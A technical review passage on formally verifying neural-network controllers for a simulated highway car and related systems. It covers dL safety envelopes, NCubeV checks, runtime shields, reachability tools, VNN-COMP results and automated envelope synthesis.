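The ABZ 2025 conference organisers asked research groups to make a self-driving car safe on a simulated highway. They gave the groups a written specification, a configuration of the highway-env simulator and several trained networks.

In *Safety enforcement for autonomous driving on a simulated highway using Asmeta models@run.time*, Bombarda, Bonfanti and colleagues tested the supplied networks. On a single lane, the standard network had no crashes in 100 drives of 100 seconds each. It averaged only about 10 metres per second, partly because it braked to a standstill whenever it had no car in view.

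Prebet and colleagues instead set out to prove safety for every drive the specification allows. Their dL model has two cars in one lane, one controlled by the network. The other car may choose any acceleration within its physical limits at any moment. The controlled car decides at irregular intervals of at most T seconds, and its braking power may vary during the drive. Neither car can reverse or exceed the speed limit, so the model sets a car's acceleration to zero when the car stops or reaches that limit.

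Let b be the deceleration that the controlled car can always achieve, and B the hardest braking of the car in front. The cars are safe if they are at least a car's length apart now and would still be so after both had braked to a stop, the controlled car at b and the front car at B. In symbols, the second requirement is

`x + v²/2b + L < y + w²/2B`

where x and v are the position and speed of the controlled car, y and w are those of the front car, and L is the length of a car.

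The envelope has to make sure that the controlled car can still stop in time after its next decision. How it does so depends on the acceleration a that the controller chooses:

1. **The car brakes at b or harder.** The envelope uses the stopping distance at b, even if the car is currently braking harder, because the brakes may deliver only b later on.
2. **The car brakes more gently than b but stops within T seconds.** The envelope uses the stopping distance at the chosen deceleration, since the car will be at rest before the next decision is due.
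3. **The car is still moving after T seconds.** The envelope assumes that the car keeps its acceleration for the full T seconds and then brakes at b. This adds `(1 + a/b)(vT + aT²/2)` to the stopping distance. The second bracket is the distance covered before the next decision, and the a/b in the first accounts for the change in speed.

Suppose T is one second and both cars drive at 30 metres per second, as in the earlier example of a braking front car, with b at 5 metres per second squared and B at 8. The table gives the bumper-to-bumper gap that the controlled car needs for each action, after subtracting the 56 metres in which the front car can stop.

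| Action | Distance in the first second | Distance to stop afterwards | Gap needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake at 5 m/s² | 27.5 m | 62.5 m | 34 m |
| Keep the same speed | 30 m | 90 m | 64 m |
| Accelerate at 5 m/s² | 32.5 m | 122.5 m | 99 m |

At a gap of 50 metres, the envelope therefore permits braking at 5 but not holding a constant speed. At 70 metres, it permits both, but not full acceleration.

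The organisers' specification suggests a simpler rule, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, which Bombarda and colleagues used. Its formula gives the distance the rear car needs if it accelerates as hard as it can until its next decision. That distance is 99 metres in this example, and a car that had to brake at any smaller gap would often brake unnecessarily. The dL envelope is less restrictive because it takes the chosen action into account.

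Prebet and colleagues also proved safety for a controlled car with another car behind it. The argument is the same, except that the danger ends when both cars are driving at the speed limit instead of when they stop. In the worst case, the car behind accelerates as hard as it can while the controlled car pulls away with the weakest acceleration its engine might deliver.

### From accelerations to three actions

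The networks in the highway study score three actions (brake, idle and accelerate) rather than outputting an acceleration. The surrounding software carries out the action with the highest score, much as in the collision-avoidance system. In a tie, it chooses the slower action.

Prebet and colleagues wrote another envelope to avoid repeating the physical part of the proof for this kind of controller. It picks three arbitrary scores, determines the winner, sets a matching acceleration and applies the same safety test as before. KeYmaera X proved that this envelope refines the original one, meaning the original could have set every acceleration the new one sets.

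The new envelope also changes the three scores, which the original can't do, so Prebet and colleagues added assignments to the original system that give the scores arbitrary values. The scores don't affect the cars in the original system, so the safety proof still holds. Once the refinement was proved, KeYmaera X needed just over a second to check safety for the three-action system, compared with about 15 seconds for the original.

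### Removing variables the network never sees

The envelope condition from this model contains several quantities that are neither inputs nor outputs of the network, including the accelerations of both cars, the current time and the time of the last decision. The condition must hold for all possible values of these quantities, but a network verifier takes only formulas about the network's inputs and outputs.

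Prebet and colleagues removed these variables by writing down what the rest of the software does. It translates the winning score into the right acceleration and resets the clock. They also assumed that the controlled car drives behind the other one and that "accelerate" always means full acceleration. Under these assumptions, KeYmaera X proved that the full condition is equivalent to a much shorter one. In every state from which the car can still stop in time:

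- "Brake" may always win.
- "Idle" may win only if the gap is long enough for a car that keeps its speed until the next decision.
- "Accelerate" may win only if the gap is long enough for a car that accelerates fully until then.

The two conditions are equivalent under these assumptions, so the short one is violated in exactly the same cases as the long one. Simplifying by hand would have been risky, since an algebra mistake could have led the verifier to check the wrong property. The equivalence proof took 105 seconds, the longest of any proof in the study.

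The short condition still contains squared terms, so Prebet and colleagues used NCubeV to check it. The network also receives data on up to three more cars, which the dL model leaves out. When the team included these cars in a check, they assumed each one drives faster than the car behind it.

### Two networks that looked safe

The proof did not apply to the organisers' own networks, because the networks' actions differed from those in the written specification. According to the specification, "brake" always slows a moving car. In the simulator, it lowered a target speed by 5 metres per second, and a simple controller then adjusted the car's actual speed towards the target. If the car was travelling at 10 metres per second with a target of 20, "brake" lowered the target to 15, so the car sped up. For the same reason, "faster" could slow the car down.

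Prebet and colleagues therefore switched the simulator to direct control of the acceleration and trained two networks of their own, one with two layers of 256 units and one with two layers of 16. They tested both in random simulated drives and then checked them with NCubeV. NCubeV returns an example input for each counterexample region, and they started more simulated drives from these inputs.

| | Larger network | Smaller network |
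|---|---|---|
| Crashes in 1,000 random drives, ordinary traffic | 0 | not reported |
| Crashes in 1,000 random drives, front car brakes hard | 996 | 0 |
| Cars included in the check | 2 | 2 to 5 |
| Time for the check | 3.6 h | 1.9 h |
| Counterexample regions | 14,917 | 11,059 |
| Crashes from counterexamples, ordinary traffic | 538 | 4,852 |
| Crashes from counterexamples, front car brakes hard | 3,593 | 8,713 |

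Prebet and colleagues report that the larger network had no crashes in 1,000 drives in ordinary traffic. Yet in the same kind of traffic, NCubeV's counterexamples led to 538 crashes, all of which the car could have avoided by braking. The controlled car also crashed in almost every random drive when it had only its weakest braking available and the front car made an emergency stop.

The smaller network's training was designed to address this weakness. In every round of decisions, a car in front had a 15% chance of starting an emergency stop, so it had about an 80% chance of starting one within ten rounds. In addition, 80% of the training drives started in states from which the controlled car could still avoid a crash, and braking power was kept constant to simplify the task. The resulting network had no crashes in 1,000 random drives with a hard-braking front car.

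A thousand simulated drives without a crash show, with 95% confidence, only that the crash rate is below about 0.3%, and only for drives that start and develop like those in the test. NCubeV checked every state in the invariant that met the extra assumptions about other cars, and found violations in 11,059 regions.

The smaller network has more crashes in the table, but it doesn't necessarily drive worse, because its check covered more cars and used a different assumption about the brakes. The number of regions also depends on how finely a network divides its input space, and a region can be large or tiny.

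### What the simulator left out

The other cars in highway-env follow the Intelligent Driver Model, which researchers developed to study traffic jams. These cars rarely brake hard, so training among them does little to teach a network to keep enough distance for an emergency stop. The cruise-control network had a similar problem, since rare crashes barely affected its average reward.

The simulator also always gave the controlled car its full braking power, although the specification allows for less. At 30 metres per second, a car that brakes at 5 metres per second squared instead of 8 needs 34 metres more to stop. A network that has only driven with the stronger brakes can therefore start braking 34 metres too late.

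Prebet and colleagues suspect that the starting positions were also too limited. This would explain why the larger network passed 1,000 random drives in ordinary traffic but crashed 538 times in the same traffic when the drives started from NCubeV's counterexamples.

The dL proof seemed to rule out some of the smaller network's crashes. In 181 of the drives in ordinary traffic and 40 of those with a hard-braking front car, the controlled car would have crashed even if it had made an emergency stop from the beginning. This happened because the simulator calculates motion with Euler's method, which divides time into short steps and treats the speed as constant during each step. A braking car therefore travels slightly too far in every step, because a real car would slow down during the step.

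For a car that brakes from speed v to a standstill, these errors add up to the distance it would travel in half a time step at speed v. With ten steps per second, a car braking from 30 metres per second stops 1.5 metres too far along the road, and one braking from 20 metres per second stops 1 metre too far. If the faster car is behind, the final gap in the simulation is half a metre too short, so a near miss can appear as a collision. With 100 steps per second, the error in the gap is only 5 centimetres. When Prebet and colleagues used finer steps, the crashes during emergency stops disappeared, but in almost all of these cases the network's own crash remained.

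### Correcting the network while it drives

A network that fails verification may still be usable if the controller monitor checks its decisions on the road. Prebet and colleagues tried two existing methods of doing this on the larger network.

VeriPhy pairs the monitor with a fallback controller, which simply brakes in the highway experiment. The full VeriPhy system also generates executable code with a correctness proof, but the experiment used a plain Python version without one.

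Justified Speculative Control is a shield, meaning that it removes the actions the monitor rejects and picks whichever remaining action the network ranks highest. Suppose the gap in the earlier example is 70 metres, and the network ranks accelerating above idling and idling above braking. The monitor rejects accelerating, so VeriPhy makes the car brake, whereas the shield lets it idle. The shield can also run during training, so that the network never takes an action the monitor rejects.

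The table shows the results over 1,000 drives. The reward is the simulator's score for the drive.

| Front car | Network alone | With VeriPhy | With the shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary traffic | 0% crashes, reward 17.6 | 0% crashes, reward 16.7 | 0% crashes, reward 17.6 |
| Brakes hard | 99.6% crashes, reward 5.4 | 0% crashes, reward 16.5 | 0% crashes, reward 16.5 |

Both methods prevented every crash. In ordinary traffic, VeriPhy lowered the reward slightly, while the shield matched the original network's reward. The car idled in 6.3% of time steps with the shield but never with VeriPhy.

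The shield worked only after some changes. Normally it restricts the network only while the surroundings behave as the dL model predicts, because the safety proof doesn't apply otherwise. The simulator deviated from the model so often that this rule would have switched the shield off in most states. Prebet and colleagues therefore checked only whether the current state satisfied the invariant. They also had to widen the speed limits because the simulator occasionally produced speeds below zero or above the maximum. The absence of crashes is therefore an experimental result that the proof alone does not guarantee for this simulator.

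Bombarda and colleagues had similar success with a program that overrides the organisers' networks when the gap becomes too short. Without it, 210 of 400 drives ended in a crash, although 200 of those crashes involved networks that the organisers had deliberately trained to crash. With it, there was one crash in 800 drives. *Enhancing Decision-making Safety in AD Through Online Model Checking* presents another shield for the same problem, which updates a formal model with the current traffic at every check. To keep each search short, the shield searches only the behaviour possible before the next check.

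### Is the model wrong, or the simulator?

Prebet and colleagues treated their model as correct throughout and attributed the disagreements to the simulator. They conclude that highway-env, as it stands, is not a reliable basis for training safe controllers. But they also ask whether they should have built a different dL model instead of changing the network's actions. They defend their choice by citing the written specification, but note that many projects don't have one.

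The reason depends on how the simulator and the model differ. The crashes caused by Euler's method are simulator errors, since they disappear when the simulator's calculations are more accurate. The model is also more realistic than the simulator about hard braking, because real drivers make emergency stops.

The different meanings of "brake" are harder to judge. It is reasonable to design a car whose network sets a target speed and leaves the rest to a simpler controller. If an engineer intends to build that car, the dL model has to include the target speed and the simpler controller, and the existing proof does not apply.

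In at least one respect, the model assumes better sensing than the simulator provides. The envelope compares the two cars' positions at any distance, but Bombarda and colleagues point out that the simulator reports other cars only up to 200 metres ahead, which can be less than the safe distance. A car at 40 metres per second that can rely on a deceleration of only 3 metres per second squared needs 267 metres to stop, so no controller can prevent a crash if a stationary car comes into view at 200 metres.

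## How far has the method scaled, and how do the alternatives compare?

The largest networks in the 2024 study by Teuber and colleagues are for collision avoidance and have 270 ReLU units each. NCubeV has since checked the larger highway network of Prebet and colleagues, which has 512 units in two layers of 256. That network failed the check, so the largest networks that either study reports proving safe have 270 units.

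These networks are small, but in 2024 they were large for this kind of verification. Teuber and colleagues report that other work on properties covering a network's whole input range had reached about 100 units. Other work on unlimited-time guarantees for neural controllers had not gone beyond 30 units in similar settings. They also report a more basic obstacle to new case studies, since few neural controllers are safe for unlimited time.

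### What makes a check expensive

The number of units in a network is a poor guide to how long a check takes. The larger cruise-control network has 256 units, almost as many as a collision-avoidance network, but NCubeV checked it in minutes and needed hours for most of the collision-avoidance networks. In the highway study, the network with 32 units took 1.9 hours, more than half as long as the one with 512. Four main factors affect the time, and most of these comparisons change several of them at once.

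Each extra unit in the network can double the number of on/off patterns, but checking time usually grows much more slowly than that. In the cruise-control study, going from 128 to 256 units raised the time from 47 to 87 seconds with the coarsest approximation.

The number of inputs can matter more. Each unit in the first layer has a boundary where it switches between on and off. With two inputs, these boundaries are lines, and 64 lines divide a plane into at most 2,081 regions. With three inputs, the boundaries are planes, and 64 of them create up to 43,745 regions. With five inputs, the limit is about 8.3 million. Extra inputs also make the Filter step harder, because its solver has one variable for every input. The extra inputs probably explain why the small highway network took so long, since its check included up to five cars and the other network's check included only two.

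The third factor in running time is the condition being checked. The cruise-control query breaks into 20 queries for the network verifier, and the collision-avoidance queries break into thousands. Even a few difficult polynomials add to the running time. For the airship, Teuber and colleagues report that the slow parts were building the approximations and searching for real counterexamples, so a faster network verifier would not have helped much.

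NCubeV can list every violation or stop at the first. Listing them all took up most of the hours spent on the unsafe collision-avoidance networks. An engineer needs the full list to retrain the network or design a fallback, but not to get a verdict. A proof of safety always requires the full search, yet the two networks that passed had the shortest checks, at roughly 20 minutes each. They had no violations to list, but their checks were also simpler, with fewer than 2,000 verifier queries each, compared with more than 12,000 for each of the others. The published times don't separate these two effects.

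### Why results on much larger networks are not comparable

Verifiers regularly prove properties of networks thousands of times larger than a collision-avoidance network, which has about 11,000 parameters. Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 VNN-COMP verification competition, proved all 18 properties of an image classifier with 138 million parameters.

Each of the classifier's properties concerns local robustness, that is, whether small changes to the pixels of a single image can change its classification. Some of the competition's other queries allow every colour value in a small photograph to move up or down by 2/255 of its range. The photograph has 3,072 colour values, so the query covers at most (4/255)³⁰⁷² of all possible images, which is less than 10⁻⁵⁵⁰⁰. The cruise-control check, by contrast, covers every gap up to 100 metres and every closing speed that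 the invariant allows.

A tiny set of inputs is easier to analyse because most units stay on, or stay off, throughout it, which leaves the verifier few cases to separate. Many more units switch over a controller's full range of inputs than in the neighbourhood of one image. Relusplitter, one of the competition's benchmarks, uses this effect to make properties harder to prove. It rewrites a network so that units that never switched now do, without changing the function the network computes.

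Local robustness is still hard to verify. Ladner and colleagues describe a test on six image classifiers in which α,β-CROWN left 2,994 of 60,000 queries unanswered after 1,000 seconds each. But an answer to such a query would be of little use for a controller, because a proof that the network brakes correctly near one state does not establish what it does a tenth of a second later, when the car has moved to another state.

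### General solvers on cruise control

Teuber and colleagues tried to solve the whole problem without Mosaic by giving it to each of six general-purpose solvers. They encoded the larger cruise-control network and its query as a single formula, once for the original, unsafe network and once for the retrained one.

| Solver | Original network | Retrained network |
|---|---|---|
| Z3 | Gave up after 510 s | Gave up after 1,793 s |
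| Z3++ | Gave up after 2,550 s | Gave up after 2,269 s |
| cvc5 | No answer in 12 h | No answer in 12 h |
| dReal | No answer in 12 h | No answer in 12 h |
| MathSAT | No answer in 12 h | No answer in 12 h |
| Mathematica | Ran out of memory | Ran out of memory |
| NCubeV | Unsafe, 87 s | Safe, 124 s |

The verdict of "safe" for the retrained network leaves out the small region near the front car where the fallback controller takes over.

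These were strong solvers at the time. Z3++ and cvc5 had taken the first two places for this type of arithmetic in the 2023 solver competition, and MathSAT approximates nonlinear terms with linear ones, much as NCubeV does. Teuber and colleagues did not repeat their runs, but random variation is unlikely to explain a difference between two minutes and twelve hours.

NCubeV also uses Z3, which did not reach an answer here, but it gives Z3 only one region at a time, and each region's formula has only two variables.

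In their work on a simplified collision-avoidance problem, Genin and colleagues replaced the curved safety condition with boxes. Teuber and colleagues also adapted this method, but it had not finished on the original cruise-control network after 50 hours.

### Reachability tools, then and now

Teuber and colleagues also tested NNV (unrelated to NCubeV), CORA, JuliaReach and POLAR, four closed-loop reachability tools that had taken part in the 2022 ARCH-COMP, a friendly competition. They ran each tool on 0.009% of the states that NCubeV had covered and tried between 4 and 12 configurations of each.

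Of the alternatives, only NNV produced a result. It took 711 seconds to prove that the car would not crash for 0.1 seconds, a single control interval. NCubeV took 124 seconds to prove safety over the whole range for unlimited time.

The comparison puts reachability tools at a disadvantage in two ways. NCubeV's 124 seconds don't include the work of writing an envelope and proving it in KeYmaera X, while a reachability tool needs only the equations and a set of starting states. The model also has an unrealistically strong engine and brakes, with accelerations from −100 to 100 metres per second squared. If a tool can't narrow that range, its bounds on the closing speed widen by 20 metres per second after one interval. This probably made the computed sets grow unusually fast.

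Newer versions of these tools do much better on an easier problem. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition with 12 benchmarks and five tools, including NNV. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) covers the same benchmarks with four tools, without NNV. All four tools in 2026 verified the cruise-control benchmark, taking between 0.12 and 3.2 seconds.

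In that benchmark the front car suddenly slows, and the tool has to show that the car behind keeps a safe distance for five seconds. The plant is more detailed than the one Teuber and colleagues used, since it includes air drag and a delay before the car reaches the commanded acceleration. The network has five layers of 20 units. The cars start 79 to 100 metres apart, with the gap opening at about 2 metres per second. Measured by the gap and its rate of change alone, these starting states would fill about 0.02% of the range NCubeV covered. They are also far from the states where the unsafe cruise controller made its mistakes, such as a gap of 5 metres closing at 25 metres per second.

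Another benchmark uses VerticalCAS, the collision-avoidance system from the earlier case study, with smaller networks of 100 units. It covers one narrow starting situation, with the intruder about 130 feet below a descending aircraft and 25 seconds away. The vertical separation must stay above 100 feet for ten seconds. At an initial descent rate of 19.5 feet per second, CORA proves that it does, even if the pilot always picks the least helpful acceleration the model allows. At 22.5 feet per second the result depends on which acceleration the pilot picks, and at 25.5 the system violates the requirement either way. The aircraft are still at least 15 seconds apart horizontally, so a violation is not a collision. CORA reached each verdict in under a quarter of a second. Unlike NCubeV's proofs, these analyses include the "clear of conflict" advisory.

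This approach still struggles on some benchmarks. One controller balances a pole on a cart and acts every 0.02 seconds, so a ten-second analysis has 500 rounds in which errors can build up. CORA succeeded only after its team shrank the starting set to 40% of its width in each of four dimensions, which leaves less than 3% of its volume. Another benchmark is a drone with 12 state variables, which CORA analyzed in 33 seconds. CROWN-Reach, a tool built on α,β-CROWN's techniques, had to divide the drone's starting set into 1,024 parts and took almost an hour.

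No tool has solved the spacecraft-docking benchmark on its full starting set. The plant is simple, and Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the safety condition, the only nonlinear one in the competition. It limits the spacecraft's speed to a value that grows with the distance from the target, so it contains the squares of positions and velocities. Mosaic is designed for conditions like this, but NCubeV can't check this controller either, because its network has tanh units instead of ReLU units.

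Sasaki and colleagues found the set of solved problems essentially unchanged from 2025, though JuliaReach had become several times faster on some of them. None of the networks has more than a thousand units. Outside the competition, *Verifying Nonlinear Neural Feedback Systems using Polyhedral Enclosures* (Akinwande, Sidrane and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that encloses nonlinear dynamics between tight linear bounds and passes the result to an optimisation solver. The paper reports an order-of-magnitude improvement over the previous best method on representative benchmarks.

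### Why an approximate invariant breaks the argument

It seems that a reachability tool could guarantee safety for unlimited time by analysing only one control interval, because the dL proof already supplies an invariant. If every trajectory that starts inside the invariant is still inside it when the interval ends, the same argument applies to every later interval.

Teuber and colleagues tried NNV on cruise control and found that it does not work. The invariant has a curved edge, where the gap equals the stopping distance v²/200, but NNV accepts only sets with flat sides. The engineer therefore has to replace the invariant with a slightly larger or smaller set.

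A larger set contains states where the gap is slightly shorter than the stopping distance, so even full braking leads to a crash. The tool therefore rejects every controller.

A smaller set has a less obvious problem, which is that even the best possible action can take the car out of it. Suppose its edge is a straight line joining two points on the curve, one at 50 metres per second, where the stopping distance is 12.5 metres, and one at 100 metres per second, where it is 50 metres. A car at the second point brakes as hard as it can. After a tenth of a second, its closing speed is 90 metres per second and the gap is 40.5 metres, which is exactly its new stopping distance. The car is still inside the true invariant, but the smaller set requires a gap of at least 42.5 metres at that speed, so the smaller set is not an invariant.

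The engineer could instead check the weaker property that every drive starting in the smaller set ends in the true invariant. This check can succeed, but it covers only one interval, because the car may end in the strip between the two sets, where nobody has checked the network's next decision.

Mistakes are also most likely in this strip, because a car near the edge has the fewest safe actions. In one experiment, Teuber and colleagues left out all closing speeds within 5 metres per second of the edge. At a gap of 2.5 metres, the invariant allows closing speeds up to about 22 metres per second, but the check stopped at about 17. With this setting, NNV "verified" both the retrained network and the original for gaps between 2 and 3 metres, although the original has known counterexamples.

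The problem is specific to approximating a given curved invariant. A reachability tool can sometimes find its own invariant, as ReachECO did for lookup-table controllers when its computed sets stopped growing. This invariant applies to one controller, and it works if that controller stays far enough from the edge to absorb the approximation errors.

### Learning the invariant

Another route to an unlimited guarantee is to train a second neural network to act as the invariant. The most common version learns a barrier function, which assigns a number h to every state. It proves safety if three conditions hold:

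1. h is zero or positive in every starting state.
2. h is negative in every unsafe state.
3. No round of control and motion leads from a state where h is zero or positive to one where it is negative.

By induction, the system then never reaches an unsafe state. The margin 2Bp − v² from cruise control serves the same purpose, but an engineer derived it from the physics of braking instead of training it.

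A Lyapunov function guarantees more than safety. It is zero at a target state and positive everywhere else, and it decreases in every round, so the system approaches the target and never leaves a region where the function is below some fixed value. VerSAILLE's theorem covers only safety, so it would not show that a drone ever stops wobbling.

Training suggests a function but proves nothing, so a verifier must check the conditions in every state. The third is the hard one. Written as a query for a system that moves in discrete steps, it asks for a state x with

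`h(x) ≥ 0 ∧ h(f(x, c(x))) < 0`

where c is the controller and f gives the next state. The query contains the learned function twice and the controller once, with the dynamics in between. If the dynamics are nonlinear, the query is as well, which is the same difficulty that led to Mosaic.

This version only approximates a physical system that moves continuously, because it does not check what happens between steps. In cruise control, for example, a car can collide between steps and be clear again by the next one. The continuous version instead constrains the rate at which h changes during the motion. Teuber and colleagues report that by 2024, researchers had verified the continuous version only for linear controllers with a single layer. They suggest that NCubeV could check such certificates in place of the general solvers used until then, but left this for future work.

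Discrete-time certificates have scaled further. Ladner and colleagues include two sets of them in VNN-COMP 2026. The first, cersyve, covers control tasks with two to six state variables and combines the certificate, controller and dynamics into a single network with 1,000 to 4,000 parameters. The top three tools settled all 12 queries, proving six certificates correct and refuting six. The benchmark supplies an early and a refined certificate for each task, which may explain the even split.

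The second set concerns a Lyapunov function with six inputs for a drone that moves in two dimensions. α,β-CROWN and a newcomer called Vibecheck settled all 80 queries, and no other tool proved any. The drone's real equations contain sines and cosines, which the benchmark avoids by using a small ReLU network trained to imitate them. The proofs therefore apply to a drone that moves as that network predicts.

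Neither approach has clearly scaled further, since these certificates have about as many inputs as the controllers in NCubeV's case studies. A learned certificate can work where nobody knows an invariant, and it doesn't require an expert in dL. But it usually applies to only one controller, so anyone who retrains the controller has to check the certificate again and perhaps train a new one. The envelope's invariant remains valid after retraining, and when the physics is as well understood as it is for braking, the invariant can include every state from which safety is possible.

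Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB, the standard file format, should make certificates easier to check because it allows a query to include several networks and to use the same one more than once. Roy and colleagues explain that version 1.0 allowed only one network per query, so users had to merge the controller and the certificate into one file. As a result, verifiers couldn't share bounds between two copies of the same network, and the file that users verified was not the one that ran in the vehicle.

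### What newer verifiers could add

Mosaic can use any other complete verifier for linear queries in place of nnenum, which no longer leads the field. In the main track of VNN-COMP 2026, nnenum finished 11th of 13 tools and settled 1,378 problems, while α,β-CROWN settled 3,164. Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with an AI coding assistant, came second with 3,108.

The ranking overstates how much NCubeV would gain. Nnenum took part in only about half of the benchmarks, and many of those it skipped involve large image networks. The ACAS Xu networks are a better guide, since they have only five inputs and 300 units. On these, nnenum settled 183 of 186 problems, and the three best tools settled all of them. The tools differed more in speed. On one easy problem, nnenum took 1.0 second and α,β-CROWN took 2.4, but on a harder one, nnenum took 61.5 seconds and α,β-CROWN took 2.3.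 Part of this difference comes from hardware, because nnenum ran on ordinary processors and α,β-CROWN ran on a graphics card.

Nnenum also received 58 penalties for incorrect results or missing counterexamples, 54 of them on one sentence-classification benchmark. The published counts don't separate the two. The distinction matters for NCubeV because Filter would catch a false counterexample, but nothing in Mosaic would catch a false proof.

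If NCubeV replaced nnenum with most other verifiers, it would need at least one run for every counterexample region in an unsafe network, because those verifiers return only one bad input per run. One of the collision-avoidance networks has more than 49,000 such regions. NNV can compute the complete set of counterexamples, as nnenum does, but it was slower than the leading tools on many of the ACAS Xu problems. A sensible compromise might be to use a fast verifier to rule out the tiles that contain no violation and run nnenum on the rest. The fast verifier would have to accept tiles with slanted sides, because a constraint such as p ≥ 0.25v links two inputs.

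It is unclear whether NCubeV still needs to break polynomial queries into linear ones. Five tools scored on the nonlinear cruise-control benchmark in VNN-COMP 2026, which has one network and 50 queries with a time limit of about 100 seconds each.

| Tool | Proved | Refuted | Settled, of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 34 | 16 | 50 |
| Vibecheck | 32 | 17 | 49 |
| PyRAT | 32 | 17 | 49 |
| n2v | 23 | 16 | 39 |
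| NNV | 18 | 1 | 19 |

General network verifiers can therefore now handle some nonlinear conditions. The organisers had not yet published a description of the benchmark, so it is unclear how closely its queries resemble the one that VerSAILLE produces. The fifty queries might each cover a small part of the state space, or they might leave out the edge of the invariant, where bounds that are slightly too loose prevent a proof.

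The table also shows that the tools disagreed on at least one query, since α,β-CROWN proved 34 of the 50 and two other tools each refuted 17. The organisers did not penalise any tool for this. Their rules accept a counterexample that misses the output condition by up to 0.0001 but do not treat it as a refutation, so in a very close case one tool can produce a proof while another produces an accepted counterexample.

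## Where do proved envelopes come from, and what if one is too strict?

Every network check so far started from an envelope that someone had already proved safe. Teuber and colleagues list three ways to get one: prove it in KeYmaera X, take it from the literature, or have a program construct it. Their case studies used the first two. The cruise-control envelope follows from the stopping distance, while the collision-avoidance and airship envelopes build on published models. Researchers continue to publish dL models that could serve as starting points, such as the model of a waypoint-following vehicle in *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* (2026).

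Finding an envelope by hand takes skill. Kabra, Laurent and colleagues (2023) observe in *CESAR* that engineers are good at listing a system's possible actions but find it much harder to work out exactly when each one is safe. Most first attempts are wrong, and the engineer has to repair them before a proof succeeds.

### Filling in the blanks of a sketch

The program CESAR works out these conditions. The user writes a sketch of the system in dL, with the possible actions, the differential equations and the safety property, but leaves blanks for the invariant and the condition on each action.

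One of the benchmarks is a train at position p with speed v that must stop before a point e. It can accelerate at A or brake at B, and it decides at least every T seconds. CESAR fills in the blanks like this:

| Blank | Formula |
|---|---|
| Invariant | `e − p > v²/2B` |
| When the train may accelerate | `e − p > vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/2B` |
| When the train may brake | Always |

At 30 metres per second, with A = 1, B = 0.5 and T = 1, the train needs 900 metres to stop and may accelerate only if it has more than 991.5 metres left. The formulas keep A, B and T as symbols, so one run of CESAR covers every train of this kind.

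CESAR finds the formulas by treating the system as a game. The controller picks an action in each round, and its opponent decides how long each round lasts, up to T, and how many rounds there are. The controller wins if the system stays safe. The states from which it can always win form the largest possible invariant, and an action is permitted if the system is certain to stay in those states until the next decision.

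The game can go on for any number of rounds, so CESAR can't compute the winning states by playing it out. It first solves a harder game in which the controller must choose one action and keep it forever. A controller that can win this game can also win the original, so the result is always a valid invariant, though it may leave out some of the original game's winning states. For the train, it leaves out none, because no strategy is safer than braking forever.

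In other systems, the controller must change its action to stay safe. Another benchmark has a robot in an L-shaped corridor that can move only left or down, at a fixed speed. It can move down forever in the vertical arm, but neither action is safe forever in the horizontal arm, since moving down hits a wall and moving left ends in a dead end beyond the corner. CESAR therefore also solves games in which the controller may switch actions a limited number of times. With one switch, the robot can move left to the corner and then turn down, so the invariant grows to include the horizontal arm. This works only if the robot travels less than the width of the corridor between decisions, or it could miss the turn.

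Kabra and colleagues tested CESAR on eight problems. It found an envelope for each in 14 to 49 seconds, and KeYmaera X proved all eight correct. Six were optimal, meaning no other valid envelope has a larger invariant or permits more actions within the same invariant. The researchers checked optimality by hand. The other two problems have differential equations without convenient solutions, so CESAR has to approximate them.

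CESAR accepts only sketches with a finite list of actions. This suits a network that chooses between braking, idling and accelerating, but not a cruise controller that can output any acceleration in a range. CESAR is also limited by the computation needed to simplify formulas over the real numbers, which grows doubly exponentially. On one benchmark, it took 26 seconds when it simplified its intermediate results, but was still unfinished after 20 minutes without that simplification.

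### Opponents with choices of their own

*Hybrid Game Control Envelope Synthesis* (Kabra, Laurent and colleagues, 2025) presents a later method that handles a wider range of games. The environment can make decisions throughout the game, such as choosing when a car in front brakes, and the controller can choose from a continuous range. In a surgical-robot example, the controller can set the damping of the surgeon's movements to any non-negative number.

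The method starts from the safety property and works backwards through the program. For each step, it computes a formula for the states from which the controller can still keep the system safe. Where the controller chooses between two branches, one safe branch is enough, so the method joins the branches' formulas with "or". Where the environment chooses, the controller must be able to keep the system safe in both branches, so the method uses "and". At a loop, the method guesses an invariant and checks it later. The finished envelope permits any choice that leads to a state satisfying the formula for the next step.

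This solved five new problems in 21 to 233 seconds each, including a highway problem with a front car that may brake suddenly. Neither CESAR nor NYCS, an earlier tool for hybrid games, could solve any of them. It also solved all eight CESAR problems in about the same time as CESAR.

NYCS solved all 25 problems in a set where a quadcopter has to reach a safe area without hitting randomly placed obstacles. The new method solved 17 and ran out of time on the rest. These problems used specific numbers, which NYCS requires, instead of symbols.

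The method uses a library of rules to make its guesses for loops, so an unfamiliar kind of loop may need a new rule. Kabra and colleagues chose examples with difficult decisions but fairly simple physics, because symbolic algebra is still the bottleneck.

### Proving sets that a numerical tool computed

Numerical reachability tools can compute invariants for larger systems, but they round their results, and nobody has proved their code correct. *From Zonotopes to Proof Certificates* (Hellwig, Schäfer and colleagues, 2025) uses such a tool to propose an envelope, then checks it in dL.

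The proposed sets are zonotopes, which are symmetric polytopes described by a centre and a list of directions. The proof has to show that, from every state in the set and under every permitted action, the system stays safe for the whole interval and is back in the set at the end. By induction, it then stays safe forever. The system may leave the set during an interval as long as it remains safe.

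The proof encloses the motion using a polynomial approximation with error bounds, then shows that the resulting zonotope lies inside the original one. KeYmaera X's general procedure for real arithmetic is too slow for the second step because a typical zonotope has 10 to 20 directions. Instead, a numerical solver finds a witness, a short list of numbers that makes the containment easy to check.

In one dimension, for example, the interval from 3 to 7 consists of the numbers 5 + 2λ, with λ between −1 and 1. The interval from 0 to 8 consists of the numbers 4 + 4μ, with μ in the same range. The witness that the first interval lies inside the second is the rule μ = 0.5λ + 0.25. Substituting it into 4 + 4μ gives 5 + 2λ, and μ stays between −0.25 and 0.75, within its allowed range. Finding such a rule in many dimensions takes a solver, but checking one takes only multiplication and addition.

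Hellwig and colleagues applied the method to a moving point mass and a model of a jet engine, each with two state variables. In both cases, they checked the last step by looking at a plot. They had proved the rule for checking a witness but did not use it to complete either proof. The numerical tool also allowed for disturbances, such as a push that changes the point mass's velocity by up to 0.1 metres per second every second. The published error bounds for the dL model are far too small to include such a push.

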